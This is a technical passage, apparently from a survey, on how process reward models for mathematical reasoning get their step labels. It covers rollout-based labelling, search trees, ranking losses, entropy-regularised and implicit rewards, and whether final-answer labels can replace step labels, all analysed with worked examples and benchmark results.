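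On Llama's seven-step attempt, with midpoints rounded down, the search tests the prefixes ending at steps 3, 5 and 4, which uses 24 rollouts instead of 48. A completer that never recovers from the lost sign would succeed after step 3 and fail after steps 5 and 4, so the search would correctly identify step 4 as the first error. With the counts in the table, the one lucky rollout after step 4 makes the search identify step 5 instead.

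The search assumes that every prefix before the first error has a value high enough for at least one of the k rollouts to succeed, and that every prefix from the error onwards has a value so near zero that none does. Luo and colleagues state this as an assumption of no false positives or negatives. Hard labels along a solution would then be a run of 1s followed by a run of 0s, and the search would only have to find the switch. The table's hard labels are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, which switch three times, so the search can land on the wrong switch. If it rounded its midpoints up, it would test steps 4 and 6, find successful rollouts at both, and mark step 7 as the first error. Labelling every prefix makes the same mistakes at steps 4 and 6, but it produces a visibly odd pattern that the binary search does not reveal.

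*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows a completer that continues from an obvious error in step 6 and still gets the right answer. The paper's search method therefore requires more than one correct completion before it accepts a prefix.

Luo and colleagues try to reduce these labeling errors by filtering the questions. They ran 32 rollouts on each of 12,000 MATH training questions and dropped those that the model always or never got right. When a question is too easy, the completer can recover from errors, and when it is too hard, the completer fails even from sound prefixes. Filtering does not prevent mislabeling when a solution to a question of medium difficulty contains an easily repaired slip, such as the lost minus sign.

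The search also doesn't apply to solutions with right answers, since there is no known failure to trace back. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes a dataset for problems with images, built by running binary search on about 553,000 solutions with wrong answers, then adding about 180,000 with right answers and marking every step in those as true. The running example would get seven positive labels in such a dataset, as it would for an ORM.

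### OmegaPRM's search tree

Binary search still discards its rollouts after counting them. Luo and colleagues keep them because each rollout is a complete solution, and one with a wrong answer contains an error that the next search can look for. They store the solutions in a tree that starts from the question and branches wherever two solutions continue the same prefix differently.

The method has to decide which rollout to search next. Luo and colleagues consider only rollouts from prefixes where some succeeded and some failed, and they want wrong answers that follow a promising start. Write MC(s) for the soft label of prefix s and len(r) for the length of rollout r in tokens. The score is

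Q(s, r) = α^(1 − MC(s)) · β^(len(r)/L)

with α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500. A wrong 500-token rollout from step 3 of the example, where seven of eight succeeded, scores 0.83. One from step 4, where one of eight succeeded, scores 0.49. The second factor penalises long rollouts. The method adds a bonus for prefixes that it has rarely visited, picks the rollout with the highest total, runs a binary search on it, and adds the new prefixes to the tree. It stops after 100 searches per question or when no candidates remain.

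With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues got 200,000 labels by labelling every step and 15 million with OmegaPRM, so they claim a 75-fold gain in efficiency. Binary search can explain only a small part of that gain, because they cut solutions into about 16 pieces and the search reduces 16 tests to four. The rest has to come from reusing rollouts. The 15 million labels cover at most 12,000 questions, which is over a thousand per question on average, and many of these must share most of their text. They kept a random tenth of the labels for training.

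Sun and colleagues compared three methods of finding the first error in the same 800 wrong solutions. Testing the steps in order took 76.7 million generated tokens. Compared with that, ordinary binary search took 45% fewer (42.5 million) and their adaptive version took 64% fewer (27.3 million). The adaptive version starts earlier in the solution for hard questions, where first errors tend to come early, and later for easy ones. It also uses between 16 and 72 rollouts depending on the question's difficulty, instead of a fixed 48, and this accounts for most of its additional reduction in tokens. The number of steps tested barely changed (2,620 against 2,539) because solutions in this set average only ten steps.

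Luo and colleagues report that the resulting PRM, OmegaPRM, raised an instruction-tuned Gemini Pro from 51% to 69.4% on MATH500. But the 51% is for one solution per problem, and the 69.4% is for a weighted vote over 64. An unweighted vote reached 67.2%, so the PRM added 2.2 points. A PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data added nothing in this test, and one trained on PRM800K added 0.4 points. With the open model Gemma2 27B, voting alone scored 54.7%, compared with 57.4% with the Math-Shepherd PRM and 58.2% with OmegaPRM.

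### Adaptive allocation

Eight rollouts are more than enough for a prefix from which the completer nearly always succeeds, and too few to pin down a value near one half. Ma and colleagues therefore let the number vary in their Adaptive Monte Carlo Search, or AMCS (September 2025). It begins with six rollouts and sorts them into three clusters by their length and by how probable the completer found its own text, on the theory that similar rollouts follow similar strategies. It then measures how uncertain the success rate in each cluster is. For n rollouts with a success share of p̂, the uncertainty is half the width of the Wilson interval, a confidence interval that behaves well in small samples:

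δ = z/(1 + z²/n) · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) )

Here z sets the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). New rollouts go to the most uncertain cluster. Sampling stops when the combined uncertainty for the prefix falls to 0.1, when every cluster has settled, or after 32 rollouts. The final soft label is the share of all rollouts that succeeded.

In the data that Ma and colleagues generated, prefixes with values between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20.0 rollouts on average, those below 0.2 received 6.9, and those above 0.8 received 7.1. Ma and colleagues compare these averages with a fixed budget of 16. The two low averages are a little puzzling because six failures out of six still leave an uncertainty of about 0.2 at 95% confidence, and stopping at around seven rollouts implies a looser standard than that.

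This rule also assigns the fewest rollouts to the prefixes that would need the most for a reliable hard label. A prefix with a value of 0.1 will often fail six times in a row, and its hard label then depends on whether a seventh or eighth rollout succeeds. Ma and colleagues train on soft labels, for which the difference between 0 and 0.1 matters much less.

Ma and colleagues' PRM beat its rivals in most comparisons, but its MATH500 scores are suspect because they report taking the training problems from MATH500 and GSM8K, and they also test on both. In best-of-4 with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the AMCS model scored 59.9% on MATH500, against 56.6% for the best rival. Its lead was smaller on two benchmarks that did not supply training problems, with scores of 13.9% against 12.3% on OlympiadBench and 13.2% against 12.8% on Omni-MATH. The rival PRMs also learned from different problems and solutions,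 so it is hard to tell how much of the lead comes from the allocation of rollouts.

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* goes further and avoids repeated rollouts by deriving step labels from a model's own log-probabilities, which takes a single pass through existing text. Its method uses rollouts at most once, to get started.

### PQM ranks the steps

The cross-entropy loss compares each step only with its own label. Li and Li keep the rollout labels from the Math-Shepherd dataset but replace this loss. They train their PQM to produce the ranking described earlier, in which value rises along the correct steps and drops sharply at the first wrong one.

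Let Qₜ be the PRM's raw score for step t, which can be any number and which a sigmoid function later squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the steps labelled correct, in order, let |C| be how many there are, and let W be the set of steps labelled wrong. A reference score Q₀ = 0, with c₀ = 0, stands for the problem before any step. The loss is

PQM loss = −(1/|C|) Σₜ log [ exp(Q at cₜ) / ( Σ exp(Q at c₀, …, cₜ) + Σ exp(Q_w + ζ) ) ]

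where t runs from 0 to |C| and the last sum covers every w in W. Each term asks what share of a total belongs to one correct step. The total includes that step, the correct steps before it, and all the wrong steps. Training raises the share, so each correct step has to outscore the earlier ones and all the wrong ones. The margin ζ inflates the wrong steps. At ζ = 4 each counts about 55 times as much as its score alone would warrant, and the PRM has to push it far down to compensate.

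PQM's scores for the sound steps of the equation were just below 0.5 because its reference is fixed at zero, and the sigmoid of zero is 0.5. The raw scores were −0.31, −0.05 and −0.07 for steps 1 to 3, and −5.4 for step 4.

The formula does not rank the wrong steps against each other, although under Li and Li's theory their values should keep falling. It omits this ranking because every step after the first wrong one is labeled wrong in the data without being checked. When Li and Li included those steps in the ranking, accuracy with the generator MetaMath-Mistral-7B fell from 44.6% to 40.2% at ζ = 4.

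In the headline result, PQM picked a right answer for 51.4% of MATH500 problems when choosing among 128 solutions per problem from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with 39.8% for the cross-entropy PRM. This 11.6-point gap is the largest in the comparison, partly because the cross-entropy PRM got worse with more candidates. With eight candidates, it scored 43.6% and PQM scored 47.6%. PQM's score at 128 candidates also depends on ζ, dropping from 51.4% at ζ = 2 to 47.8% at ζ = 4. For the two weaker generators, ζ = 4 works better, beating cross-entropy by 2.6 and 2.0 points at 128 candidates, while ζ = 2 falls slightly below cross-entropy. The ranking loss does seem to help, but only by about two to eight points if the same ζ is used for all three generators.

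A better loss function cannot correct a wrong label. If the lucky rollout in the table gives step 4, which lost the minus sign, a hard label of 1, PQM's loss trains the model to score that step above all three correct steps before it. In the actual case, PQM still gave step 4 a very low score, presumably because most errors of this kind in its training data are labeled correctly.

### Labels between soft and hard

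Studies conflict on whether soft or hard labels are better. Wang and colleagues found no real difference. Luo and colleagues found that PRMs trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of individual steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, found that hard labels did better in most of their best-of-N tests, especially with many candidates. They also derived a label between the two.

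Their starting point is a common objective in reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers but charges the policy for straying from its initial behaviour. A parameter η sets the terms, and a larger η makes straying cheaper. The best policy under this objective takes the initial policy's probability for each solution, multiplies it by e^η if the answer is right, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The matching reward for a prefix is

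r(prefix) = (1/η) ln E[ e^(η·z) ]

where z is 1 for a rollout with a right answer and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over rollouts from the initial policy. If K of N rollouts succeed, this becomes

label = (1/η) ln( 1 − K/N + (K/N)·e^η )

As η approaches 0, the label approaches K/N, the soft label. As η grows, the label approaches 1 whenever K is at least 1, which is the hard label. Step 4 of the example, with one success in eight, gets 0.125 as a soft label, 0.29 at η = 2, 0.79 at η = 10, and 1 as a hard label. Step 3, with seven successes, changes less, from 0.875 as a soft label to 0.94 at η = 2 and 0.99 at η = 10. Choosing η therefore mostly means deciding how much credit to give a rare success. The formula does not distinguish a difficult but sound step from a flawed one that the completer happened to repair.

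Zhang, Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per problem and 16 rollouts per step, and trained PRMs on about 1.5 million step labels from each of two completers. In best-of-N, they report that the entropy-regularised PRM beat the other reward models by about 1 point on GSM8K and 2 to 3 on MATH. They also had each PRM pick the best of 16 solutions to every training question, then fine-tuned the policy on those solutions. Mistral-7B started at 28.6% on MATH and reached 30.4% with soft labels, 31.5% with hard labels and 32.5% with entropy-regularised labels. The standard deviations over repeated runs were 0.4 to 0.8, so the lead over hard labels is real but small. The entropy-regularised labels also benefited from tuning a parameter, η, which soft and hard labels don't have. Of the seven values tried, the best was 1 or 2 for MATH and 15 for GSM8K.

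All of these labels omit the number of rollouts used to compute them. One success in 8 and four in 32 both give a soft label of 0.125, although the second estimate is much more reliable. Li and colleagues argue that treating this share as the true value can make the PRM fit sampling noise, so they train on the count itself, K successes in N trials. If the PRM outputs only a single probability and N is the same everywhere, this changes nothing, because the same probability maximizes the likelihood of the count and minimizes the cross-entropy. The count becomes useful when the PRM also predicts how reliable its score is.

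## Step scores learned from whole-solution labels

Several newer methods avoid the extra computation of repeated rollouts. They train a model on outcome labels and derive step scores from how it computes its prediction for the whole solution. But a single label is not enough to identify which step is wrong, so each method adds an assumption about how steps affect the outcome.

### The implicit PRM

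Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed that an ORM built in a particular way already contains step scores. They start with two copies of a language model, train one and leave the other, the reference model, unchanged. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained copy writes solution y, and π_ref(y) for the same probability under the reference model. The reward for the solution is

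r(y) = β log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where β is a positive constant. The reward is positive if training has made the solution more probable. In the simplest version, a sigmoid turns the reward into a predicted probability of a right answer, and the usual cross-entropy loss compares this with the outcome label.

A language model writes a solution piece by piece, so the solution's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the prefix before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

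r(y) = Σₜ β log [ π(step t | cₜ₋₁) / π_ref(step t | cₜ₋₁) ]

Each term is the reward for one step, and the same split works for single tokens. Let qₜ be the sum of the first t terms. Yuan and colleagues prove that

qₜ = β log E[ e^(r(y)/β) ]

where E is the average over all the continuations that the reference model might write from prefix cₜ. The proof is short. By definition, e^(r(y)/β) equals π(y)/π_ref(y). Averaging multiplies each continuation by its reference probability, which cancels the same factor in the denominator. That leaves the trained model's probabilities for all possible continuations, which sum to 1, so only the ratio for the prefix remains. Multiplying its logarithm by β gives qₜ.

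The implicit PRM's formula is the same as the entropy-regularised label's, with η = 1/β, except that it averages the model's own reward instead of the checked outcomes of actual rollouts. The identity holds for any two language models, even before training, when the copies are identical and every qₜ is 0, so it doesn't guarantee that the scores match a prefix's real chance of success. They match only if the learned reward is also accurate on continuations that were not in the training data.

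### A three-step example

Take a shortened version of the running example, with invented probabilities and β = 1.

| Step | Trained model | Reference model | Ratio | Step reward | Accumulated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Squares both sides correctly | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2. Loses the minus sign | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.20 |
| 3. Answers 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.69 | −0.51 |

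The total reward is −0.51, which the sigmoid converts into a 37.5% chance that the answer is correct. Step 2 has the lowest reward, as it should.

The accumulated score after step 2 also illustrates the identity. The reference model answers 5 with probability 0.3 and writes something else with probability 0.7. We treat all other continuations as one, to which the trained model assigns the remaining probability of 0.4. The whole solution then has a reward of −0.51 if it ends in 5 and −1.76 otherwise. Under the reference model, the average of e^r is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.17 = 0.30, and log 0.30 is −1.20, as in the table.

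With those two rewards fixed, the score approaches their average as β grows, like a soft label, and their maximum as β shrinks toward zero, like a hard label. At β = 10 the score is −1.37, close to the plain average of −1.39. At β = 0.05 it is −0.57, close to the better continuation's −0.51.

Yuan and colleagues argue that a score between these extremes should be more accurate, because hard labels overestimate value and soft labels underestimate it when the completer is weak. But their experiments use β = 0.05, near the hard-label end. At that setting, a continuation that the reference model writes once in a thousand attempts still contributes its full reward minus 0.35, so a rare recovery can keep a flawed prefix's score high.

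The split has a more basic problem. The loss depends only on the total of −0.51, so if steps 1 and 2 swapped ratios, the loss would stay the same but the sound step would get the blame. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) makes this criticism and notes that such scores may rank whole solutions well while failing to locate errors, especially in an unfamiliar format. It proposes training the score at every prefix directly against the outcome.

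Other solutions can help determine how the reward is divided among the steps. If many training solutions begin with step 1, and those that then lose the minus sign fail more often, a low reward for step 2 fits all of them. The implicit PRM therefore relies on errors that recur in comparable solutions and make correct answers less likely. The running example violates this assumption, since its outcome label is 1 and the loss pushes up every step's log-ratio equally, including that of the step that loses the sign.

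### Selecting solutions with the implicit PRM

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. They tested four losses, including the cross-entropy loss above and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of right and wrong solutions. They ran best-of-N on MATH500 with three generators, scoring each solution by its lowest step reward. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the generators and over N = 4, 16 and 64.

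| Reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 50.4 |
| Implicit PRM, NCA (another loss on pairs) | 49.4 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 48.4 |
| Implicit PRM, KTO (a loss on single solutions) | 45.7 |
| Math-Shepherd method, same training data | 47.8 |
| Reference model's own probabilities, no reward training | 45.8 |

Three of the four versions beat the Math-Shepherd method, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. The saving in compute is more impressive, since Math-Shepherd used 38.8 times as much as the cross-entropy version for data collection and training. The baseline in the last row, which simply prefers text to which an untrained Llama assigns high probability, comes within 5 points of the best implicit PRM and matches the worst.

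Training the DPO version further on Math-Shepherd step labels left its average almost unchanged. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because these labels were noisy and a different training method might have used them better. The result also provides little evidence about locating errors, since best-of-N only checks the final answer.

### EurusPRM on ProcessBench

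Zhang and colleagues, the Qwen team at Alibaba, later used ProcessBench to test directly how well two implicit PRMs locate errors. The two 7-billion-parameter models, EurusPRM-Stage1 and EurusPRM-Stage2, came from the developers of PRIME, a reinforcement learning method. The table compares them with two PRMs that the Qwen team trained from its own 7-billion-parameter model. The middle columns give percent accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones.

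| PRM | GSM8K, flawed | GSM8K, sound | Omni-MATH, flawed | Omni-MATH, sound | Average F1, all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 46.9 | 42.0 | 21.9 | 24.5 | 31.2 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 51.2 | 44.0 | 23.1 | 19.1 | 31.3 |
| Qwen, Math-Shepherd labels | 46.4 | 95.9 | 4.0 | 95.0 | 28.9 |
| Qwen, human labels (PRM800K) | 53.1 | 95.3 | 29.8 | 86.1 | 56.5 |

The implicit PRMs (the EurusPRMs) and the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels have similar F1 scores but make opposite errors. On Omni-MATH, the Math-Shepherd PRM accepts nearly every solution. The EurusPRMs report errors in more than half of the error-free GSM8K solutions and at least three quarters of the error-free Omni-MATH ones. In best-of-8 selection, the EurusPRMs averaged 61.6% and 62.0%, compared with 66.2% for majority voting.

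These ProcessBench scores differ between papers. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, list the same two models at 34.5 and 46.6, and classify Stage2 as trained partly on labels from a stronger model. The scores may differ because of how implicit rewards are converted into verdicts, since these rewards have no natural cut-off between right and wrong. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tested an implicit PRM with several conversions, such as the difference or the ratio between the scores at the ends of adjacent steps, and kept the conversion and threshold that worked best on the GSM8K part of the benchmark.

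Fan and colleagues also provide a fairer comparison by training different kinds of PRM from the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. An implicit PRM had an F1 of 26.7 when trained on 3,200 solutions and 41.5 when trained on 197,000. SCAN, which uses rollout labels with noise reduction, reached 61.7. Yet in best-of-8, the implicit PRM trained on 197,000 solutions scored 68.8%, almost the same as SCAN's 69.2%. This is the pattern to expect if outcome labels determine the total reward reasonably well but only loosely constrain how it is divided among the steps.

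### Pooling that stresses the weakest step

Instead of splitting a total, a model can score each step separately and pool the scores into a prediction for the whole solution. Kim, Liu and Wei (2026), in *Learning Discriminative Process Reward Models without Step Labels*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, treat the quality of each step as a hidden variable. They pool the scores with a function that gives low ones extra influence, such as the geometric mean:

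P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

The outcome loss compares P with z, and training adjusts the step scores through the pooling formula. Kim and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and their code also supports pooling by minimum, smoothed minimum or product. Unlike an implicit PRM, the trained model scores solutions without a reference model. Kim and colleagues report competitive results in search and on PRM benchmarks.

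Suppose the scores for three steps are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. Their geometric mean is 0.52, well below the ordinary mean of 0.63. If the answer is wrong, a cross-entropy loss on the geometric mean lowers all three scores, but the gradient on each step's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the step's score. The gradients are in the ratio 1 : 8 : 2, so the second step, which already has the lowest score, receives 73% of the total.

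For a right answer, the loss is −log P, which equals the average of −log pₜ over the steps. This is the ORM loss with the label 1 copied onto every step, so geometric-mean pooling doesn't reduce the ORM's false positives. In the running example, it still trains the score of the step that loses the minus sign towards 1. Geometric-mean pooling can reduce false negatives, because it doesn't have to penalize the sound steps in a failed solution as much as the faulty ones.

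This pooling assumes that a solution succeeds when its weakest step is good and fails when that step is bad. Even when this is true, the model can learn to give the lowest score to the wrong step. If it initially scores a sound but unusual step lowest, the loss reinforces that choice, and only other solutions containing the same step can correct it. The model can also easily settle on the final step, because that step states the answer.

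*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) treats each factor in the product as the probability that no error occurs at that step, given that none has occurred before. The product is then the probability that the whole solution is free of errors. In this model, a solution cannot recover from an error.

### RSP: errors that later steps can repair

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) drops that restriction. Its method, RSP, gives every prefix one of two states: valid, or invalid because it contains an unresolved error. For each step the model predicts a break probability, that the step makes a valid state invalid, and a repair probability, that it makes an invalid state valid again. The chance of being valid then follows from step to step:

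valid after = valid before · (1 − break) + (1 − valid before) · repair

Suppose a prefix is valid with probability 0.95, and the next step, which loses the minus sign, has a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0.05. The probability that the extended prefix is valid drops to about 0.10. If the step after that restores the sign, with a repair probability of 0.8 and a break probability of 0.05, the probability rises to 0.81.

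Human step labels train the intermediate states, while outcome labels train only the final state. The step labels come from a random fifth of PRM800K, and the outcome labels come from AceMath-RM. AceMath-RM's developers had already ranked and filtered its solutions with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, so its labels carry somewhat more information than a check of final answers. Each batch contained three outcome-labelled solutions for every one with step labels.

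The next table compares RSP with other ways of using such data, all built on Qwen3-4B. Best-of-N is the average accuracy on MATH500 over six generators and five values of N from 8 to 128. A single sample averaged 64.4%.

| PRM | Labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | step | 56.6 | 69.1 |
| Outcome label copied to every step | outcome | 37.6 | 73.9 |
| Pseudo-label PRM | both | 2.1 | 66.1 |
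| Ordinary PRM, outcome label on last step | both | 61.5 | 73.6 |
| Product of no-error probabilities | both | 46.3 | 73.4 |
| RSP | both | 65.8 | 74.4 |
| RSP without outcome labels | step | 58.3 | 72.0 |
| RSP without step labels | outcome | 56.2 | 74.2 |

The pseudo-label PRM was trained on the human labels in the ordinary way. On the outcome-labelled solutions, it used its own predictions as step labels, rounding scores of at least 0.9 to 1 and scores of at most 0.1 to 0. This began at the start of training, when confident predictions could easily be wrong, and the procedure never checked them against the outcome. Its F1 of 2.1 means it was right about only 1% or 2% of either the flawed solutions or the sound ones. It still picked slightly better answers than a single random sample, and in beam search, where a PRM chooses which partial solutions to continue, it beat the ordinary PRM in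 five of six comparisons on the same 4-billion-parameter model.

RSP scores 9.2 points higher than the ordinary PRM on ProcessBench. Adding only the outcome label to the last step, without any break or repair probabilities, achieves 4.9 points of that gain, more than half. Setting the repair probability to zero lowers RSP's score by only 1.3 points.

The most surprising result is in the last row, where RSP, an O-PRM trained without human step labels, nearly matches the ordinary PRM at finding errors and is much better at selecting answers. It also scores 18.6 points higher than the model that copies the outcome label to every step. Filtering the outcome labels may account for some of its strength, but the model's structure evidently matters too.

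RSP can infer that an intermediate error exists only if a right answer means that no error remains at the end. This does not hold in the running example, where the answer, 5, is right but no step restores the lost sign. Because the answer is right, the model has to end in a valid state. It can fit the outcome label by treating the lost sign as harmless or by treating the wrong factorisation, which cancels it, as a repair, and both are false positives.

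The outcome label also has little influence on early steps. At each step back, its influence is multiplied by 1 − break − repair. The median of this factor in the trained model was 0.092, so a typical step passes back less than a tenth of the signal. Each state therefore also depends only weakly on the one before, and the trained RSP behaves rather like an ordinary PRM that scores each prefix separately. The signal that does get through is still useful, since blocking it reduced the ProcessBench score by 4.0 points.

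### TIPS: training a judge on its verdict

In TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision, September 2026), Fan and colleagues give a language model a problem and a solution. The model writes out its reasoning, then a label for each step, then a verdict on the final answer. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the outcome label and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels.

Training uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same input. If six of eight responses reach the right verdict, each of the six gets an advantage of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and the other two get −0.75. GRPO applies this advantage to every token in the response, so it also makes the thoughts and step labels that come with right verdicts more likely. The model should therefore learn to check carefully if doing so leads to better verdicts.

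Fan and colleagues support this with an inequality from information theory:

information about steps ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the written thoughts add about the true step labels Y. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome D given R, the model's internal representation before it starts to think. H_b(Pₑ) grows with the verdict's error rate Pₑ until that rate reaches one half, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty that would remain if all the step labels were also known. For example, if H(D | R) is 0.9 bits, the error rate is 5% (which makes H_b(Pₑ) 0.29 bits) and H(D | Y, R) is 0.2 bits, the thoughts must add at least 0.41 bits of information about the step labels.

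That guarantee is weak because the outcome is either correct or incorrect, so the right side of the inequality can never exceed one bit. Identifying the first error in a seven-step solution, or reporting that there is none, can take up to three bits. A judge could satisfy the inequality by solving the problem, comparing answers and concluding that there must be an error somewhere.

The experiments are more persuasive. Fan and colleagues trained on just 3,200 solutions to problems from MATH and measured F1 on ProcessBench.

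| Judge | Before TIPS | After TIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 63.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 60.3 | 85.2 |

For comparison, the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM, trained on rollout labels that a language-model judge had confirmed, scored 78.3, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 as an untrained judge. Before TIPS began, both Qwen3 models already beat the 56.5 scored by the PRM trained on human labels, so outcome labels improved a skill the models already had here. A version that wrote step labels without any thoughts started at 47.5 and gained only 0.7 points.

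Better problem-solving does not explain the gain. When Fan and colleagues trained the Instruct model to solve problems instead of judging solutions, its ProcessBench score fell slightly, to 62.8. They also had two annotators with doctoral-level training check the Instruct judge's work on 60 solutions. The judge located the first error correctly in 47, and in 38 of those it also explained the error correctly. This judge is a slower PRM, because it writes about 1,800 tokens per solution.

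TIPS needs solutions whose outcome is hard to predict without checking the steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seems to have learned to predict outcomes without this checking. Its verdicts improved quickly during training, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Spurious solutions can also cost a careful judge its reward. A judge that spots the lost minus sign in the running example and concludes that the answer is wrong gets no reward, while one that approves every step and the answer gets the full reward.

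The link between steps and outcomes is even looser for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools. On a benchmark of agent transcripts, TIPS raised the accuracy of finding the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average across three models. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the ways agents fail, such as omitting a necessary action, which leaves no clearly wrong step in the transcript.

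## When final answers can stand in for step labels

Much of the case for replacing step labels with final answers goes back to a DeepMind paper, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022). Uesato and colleagues trained an ORM on final answers alone and compared its step-by-step predictions with human labels. Surprisingly, the ORM agreed with the human labels (85% of steps) more often than with the outcome labels it was trained on (77%).

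### The ORM that matched human labels

Training and the comparison both used GSM8K. A 70-billion-parameter language model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The ORM learned to output "correct" or "incorrect" after every step. For the human labels, annotators read the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. Steps before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. A major mistake could be a false statement or any step that someone would have to undo to reach the correct solution. A true step that led nowhere could therefore count as a mistake, so these labels are slightly closer to value than labels based only on correctness would be.

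The comparison covers 913 steps from only 162 solutions, so the gap of eight points comes to about 73 steps. Part of this gap would appear with any good ORM. Suppose a solution starts well and goes wrong at step 5. Every step gets an outcome label of 0, even though the first step shows no sign of the later error. If most solutions that begin this way succeed, the ORM's best prediction at that step is "correct", which matches the annotators' label and contradicts the outcome label.

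The last step is a stricter test. At that point the ORM's input is the whole solution, and the two labels differ only if the answer is right but the reasoning is flawed. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM still agreed more often with the annotators than with the final-answer labels. It must therefore have rejected more of these spurious solutions than it accepted, even though every spurious solution in its training data was labeled "correct". This result is more interesting, but it rests on at most 162 steps, and probably only a handful of them belong to spurious solutions.

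Their explanation is that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the one given. A second experiment supports this. Annotators took 200 solutions with correct final answers from each of several systems and checked them for reasoning errors. Some of the policies were trained on GSM8K's reference solutions, while others started from a few worked examples and were then trained repeatedly on their own output.

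| What the policy learned from | How the system chose among 96 solutions | Reasoning errors (% of right answers) | Wrong final answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | majority vote | 19.8 | 23.5 |
| Own solutions with right answers | ORM | 12.4 | 16.6 |
| Own solutions with the highest ORM scores | ORM | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| Reference solutions | majority vote | 11.4 | 22.3 |
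| Reference solutions | ORM | 4.4 | 14.8 |
| Reference solutions | PRM | 3.5 | 14.1 |

With the policy trained on reference solutions, choosing solutions with the ORM instead of by vote cut reasoning errors from 11.4% to 4.4%. All the solutions counted here had right answers, so the ORM was responding to something other than the answer. The ORM also helped in training: a policy trained on any solution with a right answer made reasoning errors in 12.4% of cases, against 5.5% for one trained on the ORM's top choices. Both signals come from the same final answers, but checking only the answer also rewards bad reasoning, such as a solution that multiplies six face masks a day by two because "there are 2 days in a day".

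These percentages are noisy. Two annotators agreed on whether a whole solution was sound 87% of the time, which is not much better than chance when nearly all the solutions are sound (Cohen's kappa was 0.34). The ORM's 4.4% becomes 0.6% if both annotators must object and 8.3% if one objection is enough, while voting's 11.4% becomes 4.8% or 18.0%. The ORM still beats voting under either rule, but its one-point deficit against the PRM is too small to be meaningful. The PRM was also a weak comparison, because it started from the ORM's parameters and was trained on human labels for only 1,560 solutions.

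Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising from this. They think the effect may depend on how hard it is for a model to find the answer without the written steps, and on how rarely flawed reasoning reaches a right answer in mathematics. They expect a weaker link in other domains, where bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome.

### Four premises

Their explanation, their warning and the mechanics of rollout labelling together give an argument with four premises:

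1. Flawed steps rarely lead to right answers.
2. The completer usually reaches the right answer from a sound prefix.
3. The program that checks final answers is reliable.
4. Checking steps is easier to learn than computing answers.

The premise about the completer matters only for rollout labels. The premise about learning matters for ORMs and for judges such as TIPS, because they must learn what separates good solutions from bad ones.

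ProcessBench provides the best test of whether right answers come from sound reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found flawed reasoning in 3.5% of right answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The rate rose with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no model was much worse than the others. Zhang and colleagues saw the same rise when they hand-checked right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model specialised in mathematics.

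These figures measure how many right answers rest on flawed reasoning, but the premise concerns how often flawed reasoning leads to a wrong answer. Suppose one policy gets 90% of GSM8K problems right, another gets 30% of Omni-MATH problems right, and every wrong answer involves an error. Of 1,000 GSM8K solutions, about 32 of the 900 with right answers are flawed, as are the 100 with wrong answers, so 24% of the flawed solutions reach the right answer. Of 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions, about 155 of the 300 with right answers are flawed, as are the 700 with wrong answers, so the share is 18%. The ProcessBench rates behind these estimates come from a balanced selection of solutions. On these numbers, an error is no more likely to lead to a wrong answer on easy problems than on hard ones. Outcome labels are cleaner on GSM8K because the policy makes few errors there. The premise could therefore also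 hold better for a stronger policy on the same problems, but the ProcessBench solutions are not enough to test this because they all come from open models released in 2024 or earlier.

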